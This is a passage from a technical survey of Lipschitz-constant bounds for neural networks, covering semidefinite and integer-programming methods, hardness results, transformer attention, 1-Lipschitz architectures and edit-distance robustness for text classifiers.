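Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output never changes by more than the input does, and L is at most 1. Summing these identities over the copies proves the same bound for the stack of ten.

LipSDP automates the search for such proofs. The two factors of 2 in the identity are multipliers, one for each neuron's inequality, and LipSDP looks for the multipliers that give the smallest bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum. The LipSDP-Neuron version has one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound.

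The running time grows quickly with the width of the network. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

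A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds inequalities for pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues present it as the most accurate, but those inequalities are wrong because they require two neurons' outputs to change by the same amount whenever their inputs do. Consider relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which has slope 1 between 0 and 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 1, but only the first neuron's output changes. With a multiplier of 1/2 on the pair and tiny multipliers on the single neurons, LipSDP-Network gives a false Lipschitz bound arbitrarily close to zero. The versions without pairs do not have this flaw.

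It is also unclear how tight the sound versions are. Fazlyab and colleagues compare them with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on L. That isn't always true for ReLU networks. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so L = 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. LipSDP-Neuron can never go below this value, because a network with every neuron active satisfies all its inequalities. A result close to the supposed lower bound may therefore still be far from L. Stacking ten copies shows how far:

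| | Ten copies of relu(x) + relu(−x) | Ten copies of relu(x) − relu(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| SeqLip | 1 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1,024 |
| Exact local constant within 1 of x = 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The three global methods in the table use the weights but not the biases, so their bounds must hold for every choice of biases. In the right-hand column, even a small bias matters, because relu(x + 0.01) − relu(−x) has a slope of 2 between −0.01 and 0. The best possible bound for a single copy from the weights alone is therefore 2.

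Later work made the semidefinite approach faster. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most entries of the large matrix in the program are zero. In 2022 Xue and colleagues used this pattern to replace the single large matrix condition with many small ones, without loosening the bound. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE (2024) goes through the layers in order and solves a problem no larger than one layer at each step, so its running time grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces the semidefinite program at each step with a formula. Their ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2025) extends the method to local constants by using tighter limits on each neuron's slope within the chosen region. In the right-hand stack, every neuron's slope is fixed near x = 1.5, so a local bound there can fall from 1,024 to 1.

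### Polynomials and integer programs

LiPopt, which Latorre, Rolland and Cevher introduced in 2019, treats the slope of each neuron as a variable between 0 and 1. The gradient of the network is then a polynomial in these variables. For the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the gradient is d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. The identity 1 − (d₁ − d₂) = (1 − d₁) + d₂ proves that this gradient is at most 1, since neither term on the right can be negative. LiPopt searches for proofs of this kind with linear or semidefinite programs. Allowing higher-degree polynomials in these proofs tightens the bound but requires more computation.

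For the stack of ten, the gradient is a polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables, and a general polynomial of that size has about 30 million coefficients. LiPopt reduces the computation when each neuron connects to only a few others, as in convolutional or pruned networks. In the reported experiments on networks trained on MNIST, it gave tighter ℓ∞ bounds than earlier methods. Jordan and Dimakis list LiPopt as applying only to networks with continuously differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU.

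Jordan and Dimakis themselves compute the local constant of a ReLU network exactly. Their method, LipMIP, works under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and has the following steps:

1. Choose a bounded region of inputs, such as all images within 0.1 of a given image.
2. Work out a lower and upper limit for the input to every neuron in that region.
3. Fix the neurons whose limits have the same sign, and give each remaining neuron a variable that is either 0 or 1.
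4. Write both the network's output and its gradient as linear constraints on these variables.
5. Use a mixed-integer programming solver to find the largest gradient norm.

If the region in the |x| example runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the input to the first neuron in each copy stays between 0.5 and 2.5, and the input to the second stays between −2.5 and −0.5. All 20 neurons in the stack are therefore fixed, which makes this an easy case with nothing left for the solver to search. The slope is exactly 1, and the certificate at x = 1.5 equals the true radius of 1.0.

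The search can take time exponential in the number of undecided neurons, but the user can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound. LipLP, a faster version, lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which also gives an upper bound.

The exactness proof requires a network in "general position", which roughly means that no input makes too many neurons switch at once. Almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy this condition, but hand-built networks may not. For example, 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x, but the deep-learning library PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2.

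### How tight the bounds are in practice

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact constant to measure the errors of other methods. They examined small networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, over inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of an image. They also examined networks with ten-dimensional inputs and 70 hidden neurons, trained on synthetic data, over every input with coordinates between 0 and 1.

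| Method | Type of result | Time, MNIST | Error, MNIST | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

FastLip finds the neurons that cannot switch within the region, then computes upper and lower limits on the gradient, layer by layer. An error of +114% means the bound is 2.14 times the true constant, so the certificate is 47% of what the exact constant would give. CLEVER, the sampled estimate, was 37% too low on MNIST and 28% too high on the synthetic data.

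No fast method was best on both tasks. LipLP and FastLip did well in the small region around an image, probably because few neurons could switch there. Over the whole range of synthetic inputs, many more neurons could switch, and LipSDP gave much tighter bounds. The MNIST comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and SeqLip, since they bound the global constant and the experiment measured a local one. LipSDP also works in the ℓ2 norm, and converting its result to another norm can loosen the bound.

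Loose bounds can mislead anyone comparing training methods. Jordan and Dimakis found that estimation errors grew during training, so a rising bound may partly reflect a worsening estimate. When they tracked the exact constant on a synthetic task, it rose during training under every scheme but stayed lowest with adversarial training. Penalizing large weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, gave a higher constant than no penalty. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise found lower LipSDP bounds after robust training on MNIST, but they compared upper bounds, not the constants themselves.

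### What the hardness results rule out

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. Their proof connects the choice of active neurons to a known hard problem, maximizing a quadratic function over a cube. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can compute the constant exactly for every such network, but the result doesn't rule out a fast method that always approximates it closely.

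Jordan and Dimakis largely closed that gap for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Under this assumption, for any c below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^c of the true constant, where N is the size of the network's description. Fast upper bounds such as the product remain valid, but none can be guaranteed to be usefully tight for all networks.

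For networks with three layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant even within an arbitrarily large factor. Froese et al. (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU neuron gives a three-layer network. If the original output is never positive, the new network is always zero and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, its Lipschitz constant is above 0. Approximating the constant within any factor, however large, would distinguish these two cases and so solve the NP-hard problem. This argument works for every ℓp norm.

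*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing a two-layer network's Lipschitz constant exactly is hard for every ℓp norm, extending an earlier result for ℓ2. It also examines whether the problem is easier when the network has few inputs. An algorithm can list all the regions on which the network is linear in about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor, for ℓ layers of width n and d inputs. With two layers, 100 neurons and two inputs, that is about 10,000 steps. With ten inputs, it is 10²⁰.

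For any fixed number of inputs and layers, this running time is polynomial in the size of the network, so the problem is not NP-hard in that case (unless P = NP). But Froese and colleagues prove, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to optimal in the worst case. Their proof uses networks with only a few nonzero weights per neuron, all of moderate size, so sparse connections and small weights do not remove the difficulty.

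If the depth is unlimited, computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with one input variable, and so is approximating it within any factor. The proof encodes many choices in the digits of one number, which successive layers decode. Depth matters here because a deep network can have far more linear pieces than neurons. For example, composing ten copies of 1 − 2|x| takes only 20 neurons but gives a function with 1,024 linear pieces between −1 and 1.

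The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for some restricted networks, such as input-convex networks, where all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative and the output is therefore a convex function of the input. The network for a single |x| is an example. Froese and colleagues show that the ℓ1 constant of an input-convex network takes polynomial time to compute, while the ℓ∞ constant takes 2^d times a polynomial. For norms such as ℓ2, several groups proved in August 2026 that the required exponent still grows with d, even for input-convex networks with two layers. When d is small, a random sampling algorithm by Shenmaier can approximate the constant for these two-layer networks. It comes within a fraction ε of the true value with probability at least 63%, in about (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial number of steps. For 10% accuracy, (1 + 2/ε)^d is 441 with two inputs and about 17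 trillion with ten.

### Why particular networks can still have useful bounds

These theorems rule out fast algorithms that succeed on every network. Their proofs use networks built to encode hard problems about graphs or logic, and a network trained to recognize digits may not be one of them. LipMIP computed the exact local constants of the small MNIST networks in about a minute on average, even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

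One can also check how tight a bound is on a particular network. The gradient at any input gives a lower bound on L, and methods such as LipSDP-Neuron give an upper bound. If the two are equal, both are exact. For the toy network, the slope at (2, 0) and the product bound are both 2.83. For the stack of |x|, the slope at x = 1.5 and the LipSDP-Neuron bound are both 1. If the two bounds differ, the upper bound exceeds L by at most a factor equal to the upper bound divided by the lower bound.

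A certificate requires only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, not its exact value. To certify a radius of 0.5 for an input with a margin of 10, it is enough to prove that L is at most 14.1. Fazlyab and colleagues used such bounds to obtain useful certificates for MNIST test images, on networks with 170 hidden neurons trained for robustness.

Froese and colleagues point out that it is hard to say in advance which networks will be easy to verify. A network with few linear regions would be, but it is unclear whether networks trained on real data have few. They suggest using training methods or architectures that make verification efficient. Building a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is one example of this approach.

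## What happens to Lipschitz bounds in large networks

In the last comparison, on networks with 60 or 70 hidden neurons, the product of spectral norms was 3 to 11 times too large. The error can be far greater on networks of practical size. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant from both sides. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower bound is the steepest slope at any training input, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix J. The two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet photographs.

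An upper bound of 10⁴⁰ on the Lipschitz constant makes the certificate useless, because dividing a margin of 10 by it gives a radius of 10⁻³⁹, far below the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic.

### How the gap grows

Khromov and Singh also studied a problem small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 45 points in the plane. The lower bound on its Lipschitz constant was 136 and the upper bound was 389. The steepest slope at a million points spread over the region was 144, much closer to the lower bound. The steepest slopes lay along the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points.

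The gap between the lower and upper bounds widens with depth. With 64 neurons per layer, the fitted trends imply that going from two to five hidden layers multiplies the lower bound by about 6 and the upper bound by about 21. ResNet50's upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. Over the last 30 of its 90 passes through the training data, the fitted trends give a 19-fold rise in the upper bound but only a 1.2-fold rise in the lower one. Most of the rise in the upper bound may therefore come from the bound getting looser.

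Width has a less obvious effect. The following figures come from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with one training run per width.

| Width | Parameters | Steepest slope at a training image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The slope peaks near the width at which the network has about as many parameters as there are training images, then falls sevenfold as the width grows. This is consistent with the idea that a smooth fit needs many parameters, though here the extra parameters lowered the slope without any explicit penalty on it. The upper bound is a less reliable guide to this trend, since it started rising again at the largest widths for fully connected networks on a small data set of one-dimensional signals.

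A low slope isn't always a good sign, since a network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the slope rose while the network could still fit the false labels and fell once it no longer could.

To test how close the lower bound is to the true Lipschitz constant in a large network, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs where ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, was steepest, and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at these mixtures were higher, but by less than a factor of 2. On CIFAR-10, moving the images with an attack barely changed the maximum. These results are reasonable evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but weaker evidence about the true constant, because attacks are designed to cause wrong answers rather than to find steep slopes, and a million mixtures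 cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. A lower bound also cannot certify that a network is robust.

Still, looseness is only part of the problem, because even the lower bound for ResNet18 was about 279. If that were the exact constant, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.025, in the rescaled pixel units that the network uses. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, a ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so even a better bounding algorithm could not have certified a larger radius. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

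### What residual connections add

ResNets use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. With this connection, the block computes x + g(x), where g is usually two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant C, the sum has a constant of at most C + 1, because the x term has constant 1.

This rule gives only an upper bound, though Khromov and Singh state it as an equality. For g(x) = −x/2, the rule gives 1.5, but the true constant of x + g(x) is 0.5. The error compounds with depth. ResNet50 has 16 residual blocks. If every g had a constant of 1, the bound would be 1 for a plain chain of them and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 with skip connections. With a constant of 3, the bound would be 43 million for the plain chain and 4.3 billion with skip connections, which is about 100 times larger.

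Skip connections increase the bound less when C, the Lipschitz constant of each block without its connection, is small. With C = 0.1, the bound for 16 blocks is 4.6. Each block with its connection then also preserves at least 90% of the distance between any two inputs, so differences between inputs cannot vanish as they might in a plain chain. This helps very deep networks to train.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

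Every network discussed so far has a finite Lipschitz constant, however hard it is to compute. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, generally do not. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. Its self-attention layers replace each vector by a weighted average over the whole sequence:

output for token i = V Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

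Here V is a trained matrix and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. To find the weights, the layer computes a score xᵢᵀA xⱼ for every pair of tokens, where A is a second trained matrix. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and, for each token i, divides the exponentials by their sum over j.

The input therefore appears twice, once in the values and once in the weights that multiply them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that this makes the slope unbounded in every ℓp norm. Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see why. Let the tokens be 0, t and −t, and let A = V = 1. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so it pays each of them a third of its attention and its output is 0. Its output changes with its own value at the rate

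1/3 + 2t²/3.

The second term is the variance of the three tokens. It appears because a slight increase in the first token shifts attention from −t to t. The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and no number L bounds it for every t. Small finite changes can also have a large effect. With t = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

To fix this, Kim and colleagues proposed scoring a pair by minus the squared distance between the two transformed tokens. In the example, a token at 0 then gives tokens at ±10 a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so they have almost no effect on its output. The layer's Lipschitz constant is finite, but the bound on it grows with sequence length.

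### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Ordinary attention also has a finite constant if the tokens cannot be arbitrarily long vectors. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, consider n tokens whose ℓ2 norms are at most R, and show that the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are spectral norms. With both equal to 1, the bound takes these values:

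| | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 100 | 39 | 3,468 |
| n = 10,000 | 387 | 34,642 |

The bound grows in proportion to √n and, for large R, to R². The factor R² is the variance effect from the example. The factor √n arises because many tokens can attend to the same one. If all n tokens put all their attention on a single token, moving it by a distance δ moves each of the n outputs by δ (for V = 1), which gives a combined distance of √n δ. Castin and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable for sequences of reasonable length.

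Another bound, for extremely long sequences, does not depend on the sequence length n but grows exponentially with R². All the attention scores lie between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so no attention weight can exceed e^(2‖A‖R²)/n, and no single token can dominate if n is large enough. But with ‖A‖R² = 10, this limit falls below 1 only for sequences of more than 485 million tokens.

Yudin and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), make the bound depend on the attention weights at the actual input. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights that a token assigns, the slope of softmax there is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0 when one token gets all the attention, 1/2 when two tokens share it equally and 1/n when all n tokens do. Luo and colleagues prove that 1/2 is also the global maximum, correcting earlier work that used 1. Yudin and colleagues turn their result into a training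 penalty that favours attention patterns with a low slope.

A low softmax slope is not enough to keep the Lipschitz constant small. It limits how fast the attention weights change, but changes in the tokens still reach the output. When every token attends to the same token, the softmax slope is zero, but attention still stretches distances by a factor of √n.

The bound is worse for a full transformer. Each layer has several attention heads whose outputs are joined, and by a rule that Luo and colleagues give, 12 heads with the same constant can together have a constant √12 ≈ 3.5 times as large. Residual connections let the tokens grow, and with ‖V‖ = 1 the limit R could double at every layer. Layer normalization prevents this by rescaling each token to a fixed spread, but its slope can become arbitrarily large as the entries of a token become equal. Software keeps the slope finite by adding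 a small constant to the variance, but with the common choice of 10⁻⁵ the slope can still reach about 316.

### Building the bound in

The alternative is to restrict the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known before training starts. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called a **1-Lipschitz network**. Its certificate is the margin divided by √2, which takes one run of the network to compute. It is hard to keep every layer's constant at most 1 without also shrinking the margins.

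**Spectral normalization**, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 but shrinks every other direction as well. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and leaves another unchanged, the normalized matrix preserves the first and halves the second. Ten such layers shrink a difference along the second direction by a factor of 1,024, so the network keeps this bound but loses most of the information that might have given it a margin.

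**Orthogonal layers** avoid the shrinkage. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation or reflection, so it preserves every length. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining one by where the constraint enters:

- A penalty in the loss can push WᵀW towards the identity matrix. Parseval networks, an early design, did this. The result is only roughly orthogonal, so the constant may still exceed 1.
- A formula can convert any matrix θ into an orthogonal one. For example, θ − θᵀ always has the form of a rotation speed, and its matrix exponential is a rotation. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of θ − θᵀ are −a and a, the exponential rotates by the angle a. Training adjusts θ freely.
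- The optimizer can keep the matrix orthogonal itself, by taking each step along the curved set of orthogonal matrices.

Another common conversion is Björck's iteration, which repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step changes every singular value s to s(1.5 − 0.5s²), so 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Conversion formulas differ in which orthogonal matrices they can produce. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform, which is related to the exponential but takes less computation, cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction.

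Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because a small filter corresponds to a huge matrix. One solution is to use the Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small matrix for each frequency, then make each of those matrices orthogonal. LipNeXt, an architecture that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson published in 2026, uses no learned filters. Its layers rotate the channels at each pixel, shift them across the image and rotate them back. All three operations preserve length. The design has scaled to more than a billion parameters.

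The choice of activation matters too. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it can shrink distances. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which divides the neurons into small groups and sorts the values within each group. For example, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which keeps the vector's length the same. With GroupSort, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x|. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the smaller entry from the larger and divides by √2.

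A residual layer can achieve the same with ReLU. The convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ relu(Wx + b).

The layer's slope is I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW, where D marks the active neurons as before. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the slope's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz for all weights. The ordinary residual rule would give a bound of 3. With one neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2relu(x), which is −|x|.

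**The loss** must then encourage large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with small margins can certify only small radii. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the network needs a margin of 0.20. A hinge loss penalizes any smaller margin. GloRo networks instead add an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 L times the target radius. If the predicted class outscores this extra class, the prediction is certified to at least the target radius, so ordinary training on the enlarged set of classes directly encourages certification.

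All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic and a valid bound on every layer. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo. In one demonstration, 98.42% of the MNIST test images received certificates at radius 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that radius. Stopping power iteration early can also make a certificate too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the spectral norm from above.

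### Transformers with enforced bounds

A transformer needs replacements for several of its parts. LipsFormer, for example, scores tokens by their cosine similarity instead of the dot product, replaces layer normalization with plain centring and puts weights on the residual connections. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider designs like LipsFormer more useful for stable training than for certification.

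In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, which gave them a proven Lipschitz bound at each step. Their models predict the next token of a text, and accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters | Shakespeare | 2 | 60% |
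| 145 million parameters | Internet text | 10 | 21% |
| 145 million parameters | Internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

The last row matches the accuracy of an ordinary model of that size. Going from 21% to 39.4% accuracy raised the bound by 263 orders of magnitude. The Shakespeare model's 60% is not comparable because its task is different and easier.

The accurate model's bound is too large to use for a certificate. This does not mean that an accurate language model needs such a steep function, because the bound is built up layer by layer, and the ResNet50 measurements show that such bounds can lie far above the slopes that occur on data. A small constant may also be the wrong goal for this task, since changing one word of a text should often change the model's prediction of the next word.

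### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

A common objection to small Lipschitz constants is that they must reduce accuracy, because a classifier needs sharp transitions between classes. In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) apply this argument to pairs of training images. If the network should output 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, its outputs for two images of different classes should be 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. If the images are only 0.2 apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 5. Lassance and colleagues counted such pairs in several image collections and concluded that a constant below about 4 would keep the training error from reaching zero.

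The premise that the network must output 1 is wrong. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2022) that a classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, dividing all its scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its answers. In the example, the outputs become 0.2 and 0, and the network still classifies both images correctly.

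The certificates do not change either, since the margin and the constant shrink by the same factor. The "middle step" fit from the earlier comparison has a slope of 20. Dividing it by 20 gives a 1-Lipschitz function with scores of ±0.05 at the training points and a certificate of 0.05, as before. The straight line gives the same answers with a certificate of 1. For two classes, the distance to the decision boundary, signed by class, is always an ideal score. It is 1-Lipschitz however intricate the boundary, and its certificate equals the true robustness radius.

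The distance between classes sets the limit on robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this distance in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020). In CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that is more than three times 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the radius that most attacks on CIFAR-10 use, so there is a classifier that is correct and robust at that radius on every training image. Lassance and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, has a slope of zero around each training image, out to half the smallest separation between classes. But nearest-neighbour classifiers usually do badly on new photographs, so the separation between training images doesn't show whether a robust classifier can also generalize.

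Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised a different objection in 2018, about how networks enforce the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network without residual connections cannot represent even |x| if the product of its layers' weight norms must stay at 1. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, with first-layer weights w and output weights a. Far to the right, only neurons with positive w are active, so their products a·w must sum to 1. Far to the left, only neurons with negative w are active, so their products must sum to −1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖a‖‖w‖ is then at least 2, so the closest the network can get to |x| under the limit is |x|/2.

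This loss of expressive power comes from combining ReLU with the product bound. Sorting activations and convex potential layers both represent |x| with a bound of 1, as shown above. More generally, Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with limited norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved the same in 2025 for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Brau and colleagues note that the GroupSort theorem concerns the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't automatically carry over to ℓ2, and that both results cover only networks with a single output. It is unknown whether they extend to networks with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes.

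### What training finds

Even if a good 1-Lipschitz network exists, training may not find it. Consider two training points of different classes at a distance of 0.2. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 0.2 between them, for example 0.1 on one and −0.1 on the other. The logistic loss is then 0.64 on each, only slightly below the 0.69 for a score of zero. Separating such a pair therefore reduces the loss very little, and training may leave the pair unseparated if that reduces the loss more on easier points.

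Multiplying the scores by a constant inside the loss changes this balance. With a factor of 40, the loss on the pair falls from 0.64 to 0.02. Khromov and Singh used this factor when they held a network's Lipschitz bound to 1. The factor doesn't change a given network's certificates, but it affects which network training finds. With a large factor, the loss is low for correct answers even at small margins, while with a small one, training keeps favoring larger margins and some accuracy is lost. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss, not the constraint, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

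Measured results do show a cost. Lassance and colleagues compared several published networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.9% | 31.6% |
| Parseval (approximate constraint) | 10.2% | 30.5% |
| L2NN (strict constraint) | 20.9% | 28.5% |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% | 18.8% |

The corruptions include noise and blur, so these are average-case figures, not certified ones. The strictly constrained network made almost twice as many errors on clean images as the ordinary one, but corruption added only 7.6 points to its error, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary network. Lassance and colleagues attribute its clean error to the incompatible training pairs, but the rescaling argument shows that those pairs don't rule out an accurate 1-Lipschitz network. The loss, the optimizer or the architecture could equally be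 responsible. L2NN had no residual connections, and the networks differed in size and training, so the table can't separate these causes.

Training can lower a network's actual slope without using the upper bound. When Khromov and Singh added the steepest slope on the training set to the loss of a small network, the test loss improved, although the upper bound hardly changed. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, also lowered the steepest slope of a residual network on CIFAR-10, whereas Jordan and Dimakis had found that penalizing weights had the opposite effect on their synthetic task. Neither method gives a guarantee, but both can make a network smoother.

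More training data helps networks that have the Lipschitz bound built in. Brau and colleagues report that adding synthetic images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would require 16 times as many images.

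## Inputs that are strings or trees

The bounds so far measure a change to the input with a norm, so they only apply to vectors. The Lipschitz condition itself needs only a metric d. A score g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of inputs x and y. Brau and colleagues define both robustness and the Lipschitz condition for any metric, so the definitions also cover sentences, DNA sequences and computer programs. The hard part is to choose a distance that is meaningful for the task, compute it, and bound each layer of a network under it.

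Distances alone are enough to build a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant, which takes less work than certifying a neural network. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) developed an efficient algorithm for building such classifiers in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, with string edit distance as one of the intended uses. Suppose a spam filter scores a message by subtracting its distance to the nearest spam example from its distance to the nearest legitimate example, then halving the result. One edit changes each distance by at most 1, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A message 2 edits from the nearest spam example and 7 from the nearest legitimate one scores 2.5. Its score stays positive after any two edits, so the filter still classifies it as spam. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) shows that a score of this kind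 can give exactly the same answers as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Why a vector encoding misleads

Networks usually turn each letter into a vector first. The simplest way is a one-hot encoding, which gives each letter of the alphabet its own coordinate and puts a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. The table below compares three strings with "abcdef".

| String | Edits from "abcdef" | Positions that differ | ℓ2 distance between encodings |
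|---|---|---|---|
| abcxyf | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| xabcde | 2 | 6 | 3.46 |
| uvwxyz | 6 | 6 | 3.46 |

Inserting an x at the front of "abcdef" and deleting the f gives "xabcde", which differs from the original in all six positions because the other letters shift. In ℓ2 distance, "xabcde" is as far from "abcdef" as a string with none of the same letters. Strings of different lengths have no ℓ2 distance until we choose how to pad the shorter one.

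A certificate for the encoding can also be too small to cover any other string of the same length. Replacing one letter moves the encoding by √2 ≈ 1.41, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.4 covers only points between encodings, which don't correspond to any text.

### Counting edits

**Levenshtein distance** is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. It is a metric, so the Lipschitz condition can be stated in terms of it. The standard algorithm fills a table with the distances between every prefix of one string and every prefix of the other. It computes each entry from three neighbouring entries already in the table, choosing whichever of a deletion, an insertion, or a replacement or match gives the smallest distance. For two strings of 1,000 characters each, the table has about a million entries.

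Under this distance, the Lipschitz constant of a score is the largest change that one edit can cause. If no edit changes the score by more than G, k edits change it by at most kG. Two different strings are always at least 1 apart, so the constant does not involve a slope, and even a classifier's final answer is Lipschitz. This cannot hold on vectors, where the final answer jumps at the boundary between classes.

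One could certify a short text at distance 1 by trying every edit. In the AG-News collection of news items, a text can have up to 85,686 neighbours at distance 1. At distance 2 there are several billion, too many to check exhaustively in practice.

### LipsLev

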